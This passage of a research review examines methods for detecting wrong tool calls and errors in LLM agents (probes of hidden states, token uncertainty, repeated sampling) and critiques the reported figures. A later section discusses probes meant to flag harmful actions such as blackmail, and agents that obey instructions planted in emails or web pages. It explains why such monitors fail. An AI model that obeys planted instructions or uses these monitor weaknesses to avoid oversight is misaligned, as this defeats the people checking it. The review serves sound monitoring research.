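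| Accuracy, classifier | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Recall, classifier | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Precision, classifier | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.34 |
| False alarm rate, classifier | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.24 |

On Qwen-7B, a detector that never warns would have been more accurate than the classifier. The classifier can still be useful, because accuracy treats a missed error and a needless check as equally bad, and Healy and colleagues set the threshold for balanced performance. If one averages the share of wrong calls flagged and the share of right calls let through, the classifier scores 0.69 to 0.75 on the three models, and a detector that never warns scores 0.5. But an operator would still face many mistakes, since the classifier misses almost half of the wrong calls on GPT-OSS-20B, and two out of three of its warnings on Qwen-7B are false.

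Even these figures may be too high. Healy and colleagues say they trained on 60% of the calls, tuned on 20% and tested on the remaining 20%, about 480 calls, but their results for GPT-OSS-20B and Llama cover all 2,411. If those results include the training calls, the classifier would probably do worse on new calls.

Healy and colleagues also tried asking each model three times and comparing the function names and arguments. This method's accuracy was 0.95 for GPT-OSS-20B, 0.935 for Llama and 0.94 for Qwen, well above the classifier's. Its recall, in the same order, was 0.79, 0.73 and only 0.45. Healy and colleagues claim that the classifier has higher recall on all three models, but the recall they quote for it is an average over right and wrong calls, weighted by how many there are of each, which always equals the accuracy. On wrong calls alone, the classifier has higher recall only for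 Qwen.

The accuracy figures aren't comparable either. Almost every call that the repeated-call method flagged was wrong, so nearly all of its mistakes were wrong calls that it missed:

1 − accuracy = share of wrong calls × (1 − recall)

For Qwen, 0.06 is the share of wrong calls multiplied by 0.55, so about 11% of the calls were wrong. The same calculation gives 24% for GPT-OSS-20B and Llama. The counts in the table agree for GPT-OSS-20B, but they give 43% for Llama and 17% for Qwen, so the two methods were apparently tested on different calls or with different labels. With 11% of calls wrong, never warning would score 0.89, so Qwen's 0.94 is five points better.

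The precision, between 0.99 and 1, is also odd. Suppose a model correctly names the test database in its first two calls but names the production database in the third. The disagreement would flag the first call even though it was right. One would expect at least a few such false alarms. There would be none if a set of three calls counted as right only when all three were right, because any disagreement would then mean that at least one was wrong. Healy and colleagues don't explain how they labelled the sets.

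### Eighteen models and three programming languages

A larger follow-up, *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026), tests the same idea with simpler probes. The researchers gave 18 open models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, 750 requests each from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of tool calls. They trained a separate linear probe for every fifth layer, using the hidden state at the last token of the finished call, and left out models that got fewer than about 80% of the calls right.

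Most of the probes had an AUROC above 0.80. They worked best in the middle and later layers, so Healy and colleagues may have lost some performance by reading only the last layer. Probes on 70-billion-parameter models scored about 0.06 higher than probes on models with around 8 billion parameters. Yeats and colleagues also trained probes on some kinds of error, such as wrong values and missing arguments, and tested them on others, such as invented function names and arguments of the wrong type. The AUROC was still above 0.75 for many models. They conclude that the probes detect incorrectness in general.

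The programming language could explain much of this. Of the 750 requests, 600 involve Python functions and 150 involve Java or JavaScript, where the models did far worse. Qwen3-8B got about 96% of the Python calls right, but 60% of the Java calls and 62% of the JavaScript ones. Java and JavaScript therefore account for 59 of its 84 errors. A detector that flagged every Java and JavaScript call, without looking at anything else, would have an AUROC of

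(59 × 575 + ½ × (59 × 91 + 25 × 575)) / (84 × 666) = 0.78

where 575 and 91 are the numbers of correct calls in Python and in the other two languages. For the four 70-billion-parameter models, the same calculation gives 0.68 to 0.79. The probes on the large models probably detect more than the language, since they score higher than this. But Yeats and colleagues don't report results for each language separately, so nobody can say how much more. Different kinds of error may also cluster in the same languages, which would help a probe trained on one kind to recognise another.

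They were surprised to find that probes worked better on general models than on models fine-tuned for tool use. In the closest comparison, probes scored 0.90 to 0.95 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 0.72 to 0.83 on Hermes-3, a related model tuned for tool use. But Llama's errors may just have been easier to recognise. It gave an argument the wrong data type in 37% of its calls, compared with 5% for Hermes, and a program that checks data types would catch those errors without a probe.

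When the threshold was low enough to catch 90% of the wrong calls, the probes also stopped about 34% of the correct calls from the 70-billion-parameter models and 50% to 60% of those from the smaller models.

Some errors can be detected before the model writes the call. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (Ke, Yin et al., 2026) studied six models with up to 14 billion parameters. Its detectors predicted needless and omitted calls from the end of the prompt, with AUROCs of 0.90 to 1.00. Detecting wrong arguments required the finished call, with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.90. This makes sense because the prompt contains both the request and the list of tools, whereas the model may not settle on an argument until it writes it.

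When a detector gave an early warning of an error, Ke and colleagues added a correction to the model's computation that made a tool call less likely or more likely. Needless calls fell from 13.1% to 2.6%, and accuracy on requests that needed a tool rose from 68.9% to 83.1%. Their method detects wrong arguments but doesn't correct them, so other software has to block the call or request a new one. Randomly chosen sets of neurons of similar size detected errors almost as well as the "few neurons" of the paper's title.

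### Asking the model again

Comparing repeated calls needs no access to hidden states, which makes it attractive for closed models. Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, tested this on eight models with 0.5 to 12 billion parameters and the same Berkeley benchmark. They drew ten calls per request at temperature 1 and measured the entropy of the results. For comparison, they took a single greedy call and added up the surprise at each token:

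U = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … )

If a model gives every token in a call a probability of 1 except "production", which gets 0.8, U is 0.22. A second token at 0.8 would double U.

Across all requests the tools could satisfy, the single call had an AUROC of 0.76 and the ten samples had 0.72. Ignoring differences in argument order when comparing calls raised the ten-sample AUROC to 0.74. Taking more samples or raising the temperature eliminated the difference on these requests, but even ten samples take roughly ten times as much compute as one.

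The rigid format explains why sampling adds so little. The models gave the average token in a call a probability of 0.97, compared with 0.71 on a set of factual questions. If a wrong token has a probability of 0.97, three samples will all include it 91% of the time (0.97³). When Qwen2.5-7B had to look up Rodin's sculpture *The Kiss*, it wrongly added the argument `year=1882`, and all ten samples contained the same mistake. The greedy call's probabilities dipped slightly at the word "year", but counting different answers can't detect that.

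That fits the recall of 0.45 that Healy and colleagues found for Qwen and makes their much better result for GPT-OSS-20B harder to generalise. The problem also occurs outside tool calls. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) cites an experiment on ordinary questions in which an entropy measure had an AUROC of 0.88 for errors that varied between samples and 0.46 for errors that every sample repeated.

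A modest signal can still be useful. Ye and colleagues held back the 30% of calls with the most doubtful probabilities, as measured by a version of U that ignores tokens required by the format. In the task with several functions and several calls, accuracy on the remaining calls rose from 79% to 86%, which still left about one in seven wrong.

Broecker, del Rosario and colleagues (2026), in *The "I Don't Know" Filter*, trained a classifier on the differences among two to five repeated calls and replaced doubtful calls with "I don't know". They score an agent by subtracting wrong calls from right ones and dividing by the total:

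score = (right − wrong) / total

An agent with 70 right calls, 20 wrong ones and 10 abstentions scores 0.5. On a set of 10,000 synthetic requests, the filter raised the score of a Llama model with 3 billion parameters from 0.34 to 0.54. On simple Python calls, it raised the score from 0.71 to 0.74, while a filter that used only the text of the calls lowered the score. On simple Java calls, the full filter raised the score from −0.10 to −0.01, which is still below the 0 that an agent would score by always abstaining.

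Part of the filter's benefit comes from the scoring method. A set of repeated calls counts as correct only if every call in it is correct, so the unfiltered agent's score falls as the number of repeats grows, which leaves the filter more room to improve it. On some of the tests, the final score hardly changed with more repeats.

One class of errors can be detected without consulting the model. *StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that reads a coding agent's proposed command, works out what must exist for it to run, such as a file or a Python module, and checks whether it exists. In a test on 2,508 commands from failed runs, the program caught about 72% of the commands that relied on something missing, with a precision of 0.94, and took about 1.5 milliseconds per command. In live use on 79 tasks, it cut running time by 16%, and the agents solved about as many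 tasks as before. Most of the commands it stops would have failed anyway, so the main gain is time. It would not stop the deletion of the production database, because that database exists.

### Doubt over a whole episode

An agent usually makes many calls in a row, and a wrong call can mislead the ones after it. Mao (2026), in *Thesis Proposal*, a paper from the student workshop of the language-technology conference ACL, proposes to track confidence through the whole episode. At each step t, the method would compute a raw confidence from the probabilities of the tokens in the agent's reasoning, then mix it with the confidence from the step before:

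c(t) = δ × raw(t) + (1 − δ) × c(t−1) × γ

The discount γ depends on how well the model predicted the last tool result. Mao sorts results into a few categories, such as success and error, and γ is the probability the model had assigned to the category that occurred. Suppose δ is 0.5 and both the raw confidence and the previous confidence are 0.9. If the model had assigned that category a probability of 0.9, confidence falls to 0.86. If it had assigned only 0.05, confidence falls to 0.47.

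Mao also proposes labeling each step by type, such as a search or a calculation, and looking for patterns over time. An illustration compares two seven-step episodes. Confidence stays between 0.88 and 0.97 in the successful one. In the failed one, it drops from 0.95 to 0.61 at the fourth step and then recovers, so the average is still 0.88. A rule that flags any drop of more than 0.25 catches the failure.

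Two episodes are too few to show that the rule works in general, and the central claim, that typed steps predict failure better than untyped ones, is still untested. The other numbers in the proposal come from related work. An earlier version of the confidence measure, applied to mathematics problems without tools, had an average calibration error (the gap between stated confidence and actual success) of 3.6%, compared with 10.1% for the best alternative. A pilot study on recorded agent runs used patterns of actions, without confidence scores, to separate safe runs from unsafe ones. The patterns gave an AUROC of 0.935, but just counting how often each action occurred gave 0.911. For failures in a text-based household game, the patterns gave 0.879 and the counts gave 0.860.

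The discount also misses the errors that matter most here. When an agent deletes the wrong database, the tool reports success, as the model predicted, so γ stays close to 1 and confidence remains high.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan et al., 2026) shows why good confidence estimates at each step don't guarantee a good estimate for the whole episode. Suppose an agent is 90% sure at each of ten steps and is right 90% of the time at each. If the errors are independent, it gets all ten steps right in 35% of episodes (0.9¹⁰). If the errors all fall in the same episodes, the figure is 90%, and if they never coincide, it can be zero. The step estimates are equally accurate in all three cases. In experiments with four models and up to 50 steps, the agents' stated confidence didn't consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over the whole run also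 hid overconfidence that appeared late.

### Act, abstain or compute more

When a call is doubtful, the agent can go ahead, stop, or use more computation on the problem. *Risk-Controlled Commitment in Instruction-Following Agents*, from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, studies this choice in a simple grid world with normal, ambiguous, conflicting, invalid and empty instructions. It compares three designs on three local models. In the first, which uses the least computation, the model turns the instruction into a goal once and a conventional planner does the rest. The second adds a confidence threshold below which the agent abstains. In the third, which uses the most computation, the model controls every step.

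From a fixed set of candidate thresholds, the study picks the one that lets through the most normal instructions while keeping an upper bound on the rate of wrong commitments below 5%. A wrong commitment is a case where the agent acts on an unclear instruction. The bound has to allow for chance in a small sample. For example, an agent would need to handle 59 unclear instructions without a wrong commitment to show with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 5%.

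On new test cases, the wrong-commitment rate stayed below 5% for Gemma and Qwen but not for Llama. Choosing the best of several thresholds on the same data weakens such a bound, which may partly explain the Llama result. Step-by-step control used orders of magnitude more tokens and didn't improve the decision about whether to act. It had no rule for abstaining and no separate check, so the result is little evidence about whether using extra computation to verify a call would help.

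In *Agents' Last Doubt*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained a controller to choose between acting, gathering information and handing over to a person. They used data on what would have happened under each choice, which ordinary logs don't contain. With a 4-billion-parameter agent in ToolSandbox, a simulated environment for tool use, the controller raised the overall score by at most 0.06.

When the check happens also matters. *AgentAbstain* (2026) contains 263 pairs of tasks, and in each pair the agent should act in one task and hold back in the other. In 63% of the pairs, the reason to hold back is visible before the agent calls any tool, for example because the request lacks a detail. In the other 37%, the reason appears only in the tools' results, so the agent has to reconsider after it has begun.

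## Settling on an answer early, rightly or wrongly

A tool's result can prevent a mistake only if it can still change what the agent will do. Researchers have therefore tried to find when a model settles on an answer, either within one response or by comparing several runs of the same task. They can locate this moment only roughly and in hindsight, and the measurements look much the same whether the answer is right or wrong.

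### Ten tokens before the verdict

Zhang and colleagues' measure, δ, compares the log-probabilities of two possible answers at each point in a response. Suppose a model has to decide whether 14 + 9 + 22 + 11 is even, using a fixed layout that ends with a verdict. A positive δ means that "yes" is the more probable answer. The values below are invented.

| Latest text | Token | δ | Probability of "yes" |
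|---|---|---|---|
| `s1 = 14 + 9 = 23` | 13 | −0.8 | 31% |
| `s2 = 22 + 11 = 33` | 28 | −2.4 | 8% |
| `total = 23 + 33 =` | 40 | +0.6 | 65% |
| `total = 23 + 33 = 56` | 42 | +3.0 | 95% |
| `parity = even` | 47 | +9.0 | over 99.9% |
| `Verdict: yes` | 52 | | |

The sign doesn't change after token 40. At token 42 the lead exceeds 2, so the model settles there, ten tokens before the answer. The lead also exceeds 2 at token 28, but in favor of "no", so a live monitor that treated the first such lead as final would predict the wrong verdict. In the real version of this task, the sign changed about four times per response on average.

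The real responses settled on an answer an average of 17 tokens before the verdict, but the median was only 10. By the example's token count, the total appears about 10 tokens before the verdict. The layout then makes the model write "parity = even" before the verdict, and the program that looks for the answer ignores that line. Part of the measured lead therefore comes from text in which a person could already have read the answer.

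This explanation doesn't work for another task, in which the model had to say whether one sum was larger than another. The model settled about 31 tokens before the verdict, or roughly five tokens into the response, before it could have written out the sums. It got 54 of 64 questions right. In eight of the ten wrong runs, it had settled on the wrong answer, on average 19 tokens before the verdict. The averages imply that the correct runs settled about 33 tokens before it, so the wrong ones seem to have settled later. That difference might help identify errors, but it comes from eight runs and can't be measured until the verdict has appeared.

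Computing δ requires a list of the possible answers. An agent's operator may have one, for example when a tool accepts only two database names. Zhang and colleagues also trained probes to estimate δ from hidden states. The estimates correlated with the true values at about 0.95 on the prompt wording used in training, but at only 0.38 to 0.44 on a new wording. Pushing the hidden states towards the other answer did not correct the model. The strongest push moved δ by 0.12 on average, compared with a typical lead of 2.6, and changed no written answers.

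A model can also settle on the substance of an answer before it settles on the words. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, gave Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with options labelled A to D, and trained probes to predict which option the model would choose. The probes could identify the choice from the middle layers as soon as the model had read the last option. When the researchers shuffled the letters but kept the options in order, probes at that point still identified the position of the chosen option but not its letter. They could identify the letter only just before the model wrote it. A tool-using agent might similarly settle on "the server from the second row" before it settles on a name, and a method that tracks only names would then place the decision later than it happened.

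### Similar runs and right answers

Long agent runs rarely have a short list of possible answers, so Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, compared repeated runs instead. They gave an agent based on Llama-3.1-70B 100 questions from HotpotQA, a set that requires combining facts from several documents, and ran each question ten times at a temperature of 0.5. At every step, the agent wrote a thought, called a search tool and read the result. The researchers took the hidden state at the last token the agent wrote in step 4 and averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs of runs:

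similarity = average of cos(hᵢ, hⱼ) over pairs of runs i and j

The cosine is 1 when two hidden states point in the same direction. Ten runs make 45 pairs.

They then checked whether runs with similar hidden states also behaved similarly. Their main measure of behaviour was variation in the number of steps, calculated as the standard deviation divided by the mean, so runs of 4, 5 and 6 steps score 1 / 5 = 0.2. Across questions, the correlation between similarity and this variation was −0.35. More similar runs were more consistent in length, but similarity accounted for only about 12% (0.35²) of the differences between questions. The correlation was −0.57 on easy questions and −0.02 on hard ones, where a warning would be most useful.

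Most of this effect probably comes from what the agents read. If two runs retrieve the same documents, their hidden states and later steps are likely to be alike. The overlap in retrieved text predicted variation better than the hidden states did, with a correlation of −0.63. Once Mehta and Datta controlled for this overlap, the hidden states had no significant relation to variation. The basic correlation between hidden states and variation recurred in two other models, and it reached −0.83 on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions, but they controlled for overlapping text only in the first experiment.

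Similarity did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. It averaged 0.903 on 62 questions that the agent mostly got right and 0.932 on 21 questions where the runs mostly agreed on a wrong answer, a difference that was not statistically significant. The number of steps varied about twice as much on the questions the agent got wrong (0.235 against 0.112), but the researchers did not test whether this variation could warn of an error.

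The marking makes this comparison less reliable than it looks. Under this marking, 23 of the 100 questions had no correct run, so accuracy was at most 77%. In a later experiment with more lenient marking, the same agent scored 92% and was consistently right on 89 of 100 HotpotQA questions. If both experiments used the same 100 questions, at least ten of the 21 "wrong" ones would count as right under the lenient rule. Including right answers in the wrong group would make the two groups look more alike than they are.

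Even if the two groups differ, agreement between runs would not prove an answer right, because some errors recur in every run. Agreement is evidence of correctness only to the extent that the model's errors tend to vary from run to run.

Mehta and Datta's kind of settling concerns the route rather than the answer, because similarity at step 4 did not predict whether the runs would agree on an answer. Their monitor likewise uses the early steps to predict whether the runs of a question will vary in length. It reached an AUROC of 0.97 on Llama, but only when it had to separate the most variable fifth of the questions from the least variable fifth. When they split all the questions at the median, that version fell to 0.73, and the best versions scored 0.85 on Llama and 0.88 on Qwen2.5-72B.

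All these scores used ten runs. With three, the 0.97 fell to 0.81. An operator using the monitor would have to start the same job several times, which is safe only if the first four steps change nothing outside the model. According to the June 2026 abstract of *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, the signal helped only modestly in deciding which questions to sample more, and a simpler method based on outputs did equally well.

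The researchers also tried to make the agent settle on a strategy. After step 3, they gave it either an instruction to commit to one, neutral filler text of the same length, or no extra text.

| Added text | Similarity at step 4 | Variation in steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.922 | 0.112 | 92.3% |
| Filler | 0.979 | 0.132 | 90.2% |
| Instruction to commit | 0.995 | 0.095 | 90.8% |

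The instruction reduced variation by 28% compared with the filler, but the filler had slightly increased variation. Compared with the ordinary agent, the reduction was 15% and not statistically significant. Accuracy did not improve. The filler results also show that adding the same text to every run can make hidden states more similar without making behaviour more consistent.

### How reading more can make detection worse

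Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026) report in *How Language Models Fail* that, for some models and tasks, the beginning of a response predicts failure better than the whole response. They distinguish committed failures, in which the model settles on a wrong path early and continues without much hesitation, from persistent uncertainty, in which it hesitates throughout.

They measured the model's uncertainty over the first 128, 256 or more tokens in five ways, including entropy and the gap in probability between the two most likely tokens. They then trained a simple classifier to predict whether the answer would be wrong from the average and maximum of each measure, ten numbers in all.

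Averages explain why extra text can hurt. Suppose a run that will fail has an average entropy of 0.9 bits over its first 200 tokens, and a run that will succeed has 0.5. Both then write another 1,800 tokens at 0.3 bits. Over the whole response, the averages are

(200 × 0.9 + 1,800 × 0.3) / 2,000 = 0.36

(200 × 0.5 + 1,800 × 0.3) / 2,000 = 0.32

The gap has shrunk from 0.4 to 0.04, and ordinary differences between questions can easily hide it. Using the largest value has a similar weakness, because a harmless spike late in the response can exceed an informative one near the start. If the failing run had stayed at 0.9 throughout and the successful one at 0.5, the gap would have remained at 0.4, and the longer text would have given a steadier estimate of it.

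However, the later tokens don't remove information, and a classifier given every token's entropy in order could learn to give them less weight. The point where detection peaks therefore depends on how the researchers compressed the response, and may not be where the model settled on an answer.

The score was the area under the precision-recall curve, which equals the share of wrong answers for random guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. In the clearest committed case, Gemma4-31B on LiveCodeBench (a set of programming problems), the score was 0.43 after 256 tokens and 0.37 for the full response. Across all 14 committed combinations of model and task, the beginning of the response scored only 0.013 higher on average than the full response.

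Thoria and colleagues chose these 14 cases in a way that guaranteed the result they stress, that the beginning was better in all of them. They called a combination committed if the best of up to six early cut-offs beat the full response. With six chances, one cut-off will often be slightly ahead by luck. Three of the nine combinations they classed as persistent also had an early cut-off that was ahead, though by no more than 0.003.

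*Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) provides some independent evidence that errors can start early. It examined a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model's work on competition mathematics, using another model, with human checks, to judge each step. Errors often appeared early and spread through later steps that followed sensibly from them. Some were recoverable from the same point in the response, so an early error doesn't necessarily mean that the model has settled on an answer.

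If committed failures recur in every run, agreement between samples should miss them. Thoria and colleagues tested this with 15 samples per question on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, using one model they had classed as committed on this task and two they had classed as persistent. For all three, agreement scored about 0.78 and hesitation within a single response about 0.42. Adding the hesitation measures to agreement raised the score by 0.026 for the committed model and by 0.035 and 0.045 for the others. The theory predicts that the committed model would gain the most, not the least, though all three gains were within the range of chance.

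The labels would also be hard to use in a live monitor, because they describe a model's failures across a whole set of questions and don't identify which kind of failure is happening in a particular run.

### Wrong answers after instruction tuning

Training models to follow instructions and answer directly might teach them to write wrong answers with the same assurance as right ones. Yeom and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen and Llama models, ranging from 0.8 billion to 72 billion parameters, on short factual questions.

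Yeom and colleagues looked for errors in which the model had given at least 20% of its probability to the first token of a correct answer. Such errors made up 16% of the wrong answers from the smallest tuned models and 41% to 47% from the largest. The shares for the largest base models were 40% and 42%, so tuning can't be the main cause of the rise. Yeom and colleagues conclude that larger models increasingly fail on things they know. But in about four out of five of the errors they counted, the model wrote a correct first token and then went wrong, for example with "Adam Levine" for "Adam Smith", and a high probability for "Adam" is weak evidence that the model had "Adam Smith" available.

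The effect of tuning is clearer in the remaining cases, where the model started with a wrong token. The average probability of that token rose with model size, from 0.31 to 0.57 in tuned Qwen models and from 0.33 to 0.49 in tuned Llama models. In base models it stayed near 0.3 at every size. Even 0.57 is far from certainty. These cases also exclude the most confident errors, because correct tokens have a probability of at least 0.2, which limits any wrong token to 0.8.

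A more direct test measures how well the probability of the first token separates right answers from wrong ones. A monitor could use this signal, since it doesn't require knowing the correct answer. The table gives the AUROC for the pairs that allow a fair comparison. It leaves out the Qwen3.5 models because their base versions often begin with a line break instead of an answer.

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
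|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion | 0.755 | 0.735 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 0.781 | 0.776 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 0.812 | 0.740 |
| Llama, 70 billion | 0.745 | 0.719 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 0.776 | 0.705 |

The tuned version does worse in all five pairs, but never by more than 0.072. Tuning seems to weaken this warning without removing it.

Yeom and colleagues also report that when a model gets an answer wrong, it spreads the probability of the correct answer over more wordings, such as "Saint" and "St". If so, a monitor that grouped wordings might give a warning that can't be seen in single-token probabilities. Their main evidence is from the tuned 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, where the most probable correct wording had an average probability of 0.26 in errors and 0.78 in comparable right answers. Much of this gap follows from how the errors were selected, because a wrong token was the most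 probable in each one, so no correct wording could have more than half the probability.

Measured by spread alone, the errors differed only slightly from the right answers, with the equivalent of 1.31 evenly used wordings compared with 1.16. In the tuned models with 8 billion parameters or more, one wording typically held at least 97% of the correct answer's probability. Grouping wordings before choosing a token would have corrected only about 2% of these errors in the largest tuned models, compared with about 6% in their base versions.

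After tuning, probes on a model's hidden states can still predict errors before the model writes anything. On multiple-choice questions, Yeom and colleagues' last-layer probes scored 0.64 for the smallest tuned Qwen3.5 model and 0.84 for the largest, at 9 billion parameters. The base versions scored 0.60 and 0.84. The paper's text reports an average gain of 0.08 from tuning, but the scores for all four sizes give an average of less than 0.03. These probes predict whether the answer will be wrong and don't measure how much its wording varies.

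The results therefore support only a limited version of the idea that training for compliance hides warnings of errors. Wrong answers look more confident in the output of larger tuned models, but in the smaller models that Yeom and colleagues probed, the hidden states predict errors at least about as well as they did before tuning. The experiments also don't isolate the effect of compliance, because instruction tuning teaches a model to put the answer first as well. Separating the two effects would require versions of one base model that differ only in how strongly their training rewarded obedience.

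## What a test of a warning signal must rule out

In many of these experiments, the wrong outputs also differed from the right ones in some other way, such as coming from harder questions or a less familiar programming language. A detector can then score well by recognising that difference instead of the error. Fomin, David and LeVi (2026), in *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, found problems of this kind in three methods that seemed to detect harmful actions from a model's hidden states before the model took them.

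They targeted harmful behaviour such as blackmail, so their results don't show how easily honest mistakes can be detected. Their checks are still useful here because a detector of mistakes can fail in the same ways.

### Perfect scores and no warnings

Fomin and colleagues found a direction in the hidden states that separated Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open coding model, from a fine-tuned version of it with an AUROC of 1.000. When they tried the direction as an alarm, it stayed below its threshold in all 143 contexts they audited just before the model's turn. It also missed all 342 cases where the model continued an unsafe response whose opening was already in place, so its recall on those cases was zero. Telling two models apart is a different task from predicting what either will do, and an operator already knows which one is running.

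Probes placed at the last token of unsafe openings in Llama-3.1-8B identified the prompt's domain with an AUROC of 0.999, but the best probe for the model's future behaviour reached only 0.801. That probe's accuracy was 5.1 percentage points higher than always guessing the more common outcome. Probes trained on one domain and tested on another showed no benefit in five of the six pairings.

Recognising the domain can be enough for a score like 0.801. Suppose the model continues unsafely on 80% of the prompts in one domain and 20% of those in another, with equally many prompts in each. A detector that gives every prompt in the first domain a high score and every prompt in the second a low one has an AUROC of

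0.8 × 0.8 + ½ × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.80

although it has no information about what the model will do with any particular prompt. These rates are invented, and the real probes may have picked up more than the domain. But the poor transfer suggests that much of what they learned was specific to the domain they trained on.

The last experiment used directions in Gemma-3-27B's hidden states that correspond to emotions, in a scenario where the model could commit blackmail through a tool. Two versions of the scenario had the same beginning, and the hidden states were indistinguishable until the texts diverged. They had to be, because each hidden state in such a model depends only on the tokens up to that point. The comparison is still useful for checking a detector, because if one appears to find a difference any earlier, its test must be faulty. For the same reason, a warning based on hidden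 states cannot reflect text the model has not yet read. If an agent opens a stale configuration file at its fifth step, its hidden states at the fourth step cannot depend on what the file contains.

Fomin and colleagues also pushed the model's hidden states along the emotion directions to see whether its behaviour changed. The effect looked less specific to emotions once they compared it with the effect of pushing along directions for cats, weather, sports and geography.

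Together with the weaknesses of the experiments on ordinary errors, these failures suggest seven tests for a detector.

| Test | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|
| New tasks and scenarios | The detector has learned the topic or format of its training examples |
| A baseline that reads only the text | The prompt alone allows the same prediction |
| Trustworthy correctness labels | The score reflects mistakes in the marking |
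| A threshold fixed in advance | The researcher picked the setting that suited the test data |
| False alarms on correct runs | The detector gives a warning on nearly everything |
| The decoding settings of the deployed agent | The signal exists only under one way of running the model |
| Proof that the signal came first | The answer, or a clue to it, was already in the text |

### Choosing what to compare

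*Exposure Is Not Commitment* (Sinha, 2026) offers a possible explanation for negative results like these. The experiments concern agents that come across an attacker's instructions in an email or a web page and obey them in some runs but ignore them in others. Sinha had Qwen2.5-7B work through 280 simulated office tasks and trained a probe to separate the runs that ended in an unsafe action from all the rest.

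| Type of run | Runs | Flagged before the action |
|---|---|---|
| Agent obeyed the planted instruction | 141 | 141 |
| Agent read it but did not obey | 99 | 99 |
| No planted instruction | 40 | 18 |

The probe caught every unsafe run, but it flagged 258 of the 280 runs. Only 55% of the flagged runs were unsafe, hardly more than the 50% among all runs. The probe had learned to recognise planted instructions but predicted poorly whether the agent would obey them, with an AUROC of 0.67.

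Sinha then retrained the probe on only the 240 runs that contained a planted instruction. The AUROC rose to 0.76, and a different linear probe trained on the same runs reached 0.85. The hidden states had contained relevant information, but the probe had learned an easier pattern from the original training examples. Sinha suggests that the same thing may have happened in Fomin and colleagues' experiments, but did not rerun them.

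A test for honest mistakes should compare wrong and right calls made in response to the same kind of request. A probe for wrong deletions, for example, should be trained on deletions that named the wrong database and deletions that named the right one. If most of the right calls in its training set are harmless lookups, the probe can score well just by flagging deletions in general, which a one-line program can also do.

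A control that removes the supposed cause and keeps everything else the same can expose the same problem. *The Probe Detected the Banner, Not the Attack* describes a probe on an agent that works from screenshots. The probe separated clean screens from those with a malicious banner, with an AUROC of 0.998. But a scrambled, meaningless banner gave an equally high score, and a direct comparison of the malicious and scrambled banners did not reliably separate them. The probe may only have detected that a banner was present. Ruddell's step puzzle lacks the equivalent control, which would be an odd definition that still leads to the right answer.

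### What the text alone can predict

Even a well-trained probe may do no better than a classifier that uses only the text. The better of Sinha's retrained probes scored 0.853, while a classifier based on which words and word pairs appeared in the visible text scored 0.855. A cruder text classifier had scored 0.793. If Sinha had compared the probe only with that one, the hidden states would have seemed to add 0.06.

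An operator might not mind if a text classifier predicts errors as well as a detector that reads the model's internals. The classifier is cheaper to run and also works with closed models, so the practical result is arguably better. The tie only undermines the claim that the model's internals give a warning that its text doesn't.

The result can also depend on the model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) compared each probe with the best of four baselines. One baseline used the words of the question, and the others used simple features such as its length, subject and expected difficulty. On 784 factual questions, a probe of Qwen3-1.7B's hidden states predicted correct answers 2.4 percentage points better than the best baseline, a difference within the noise. On the obscure questions among them, the probe did 2.5 points worse than the best baseline.

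For Llama 3.2 3B, the hidden states added 21 to 25 points on samples from TriviaQA and PopQA, another set of factual questions. These gains were 2.2 and 5.7 times as large as Qwen's. Kazei points out that training for the Llama 3 family included a stage that taught the model to decline questions it would otherwise get confidently wrong, while the reports on the other models describe no such stage. That might explain the difference, but the experiment didn't test it.

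A small advantage for the probe can also come from luck. Kazei reports the best probe from 29 layers and the best of four baselines. The probe has more chances to score well by luck, so its expected advantage is slightly above zero even if the hidden states add no information. Kazei therefore warns against reading much into a margin of a couple of points.

On Kirin's second set of logic questions, a fuller baseline cut the gain from adding the hidden states by about two thirds. The hidden states raised the AUROC by 0.153 when the baseline was only the model's confidence in its tokens. Kirin then added to the baseline six facts about each question, such as its length and the number of logical steps it needed. The new baseline scored 0.681, the hidden states alone 0.683 and the two together 0.734. The remaining gain of 0.053 had a 95% interval from −0.006 to 0.109. That interval depended on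 how the software broke ties when it divided the questions into groups, and it excluded zero in 16 of 31 random ways of breaking them.

Comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question controls for the question's difficulty, but the responses can still differ in other ways. In 78% of Kirin's 237 pairs, the right answer came later in the response than the wrong one. The probe gave the right answer the higher score in 76% of those pairs, but in only 52% of the others. It seems to have detected early signs that a response would soon state its answer, and on these puzzles early answers were often wrong. On GSM8K, where right and wrong answers came at similar points, the probe gave the right answer the higher score in just 53% of pairs, which is consistent with guessing.

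### From invented statements to a model's own sentences

Researchers have trained many probes of factual truth on sentences built from templates. They make a false sentence by replacing the correct value with a random one, as in "Hydrogen has an atomic number of 34". A language model would rarely write such a sentence, so a probe that detects it might miss the mistakes a model actually makes.

Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, repeated a 2023 experiment by Azaria and Mitchell on sentences of this kind. The probe is a small neural network that reads the hidden state at the last token of a statement. For Llama 2-7B, its best average accuracy on subjects left out of its training was 83%. Accuracy fell to 77% when the researchers replaced the random values with wrong ones that were plausible according to the model.

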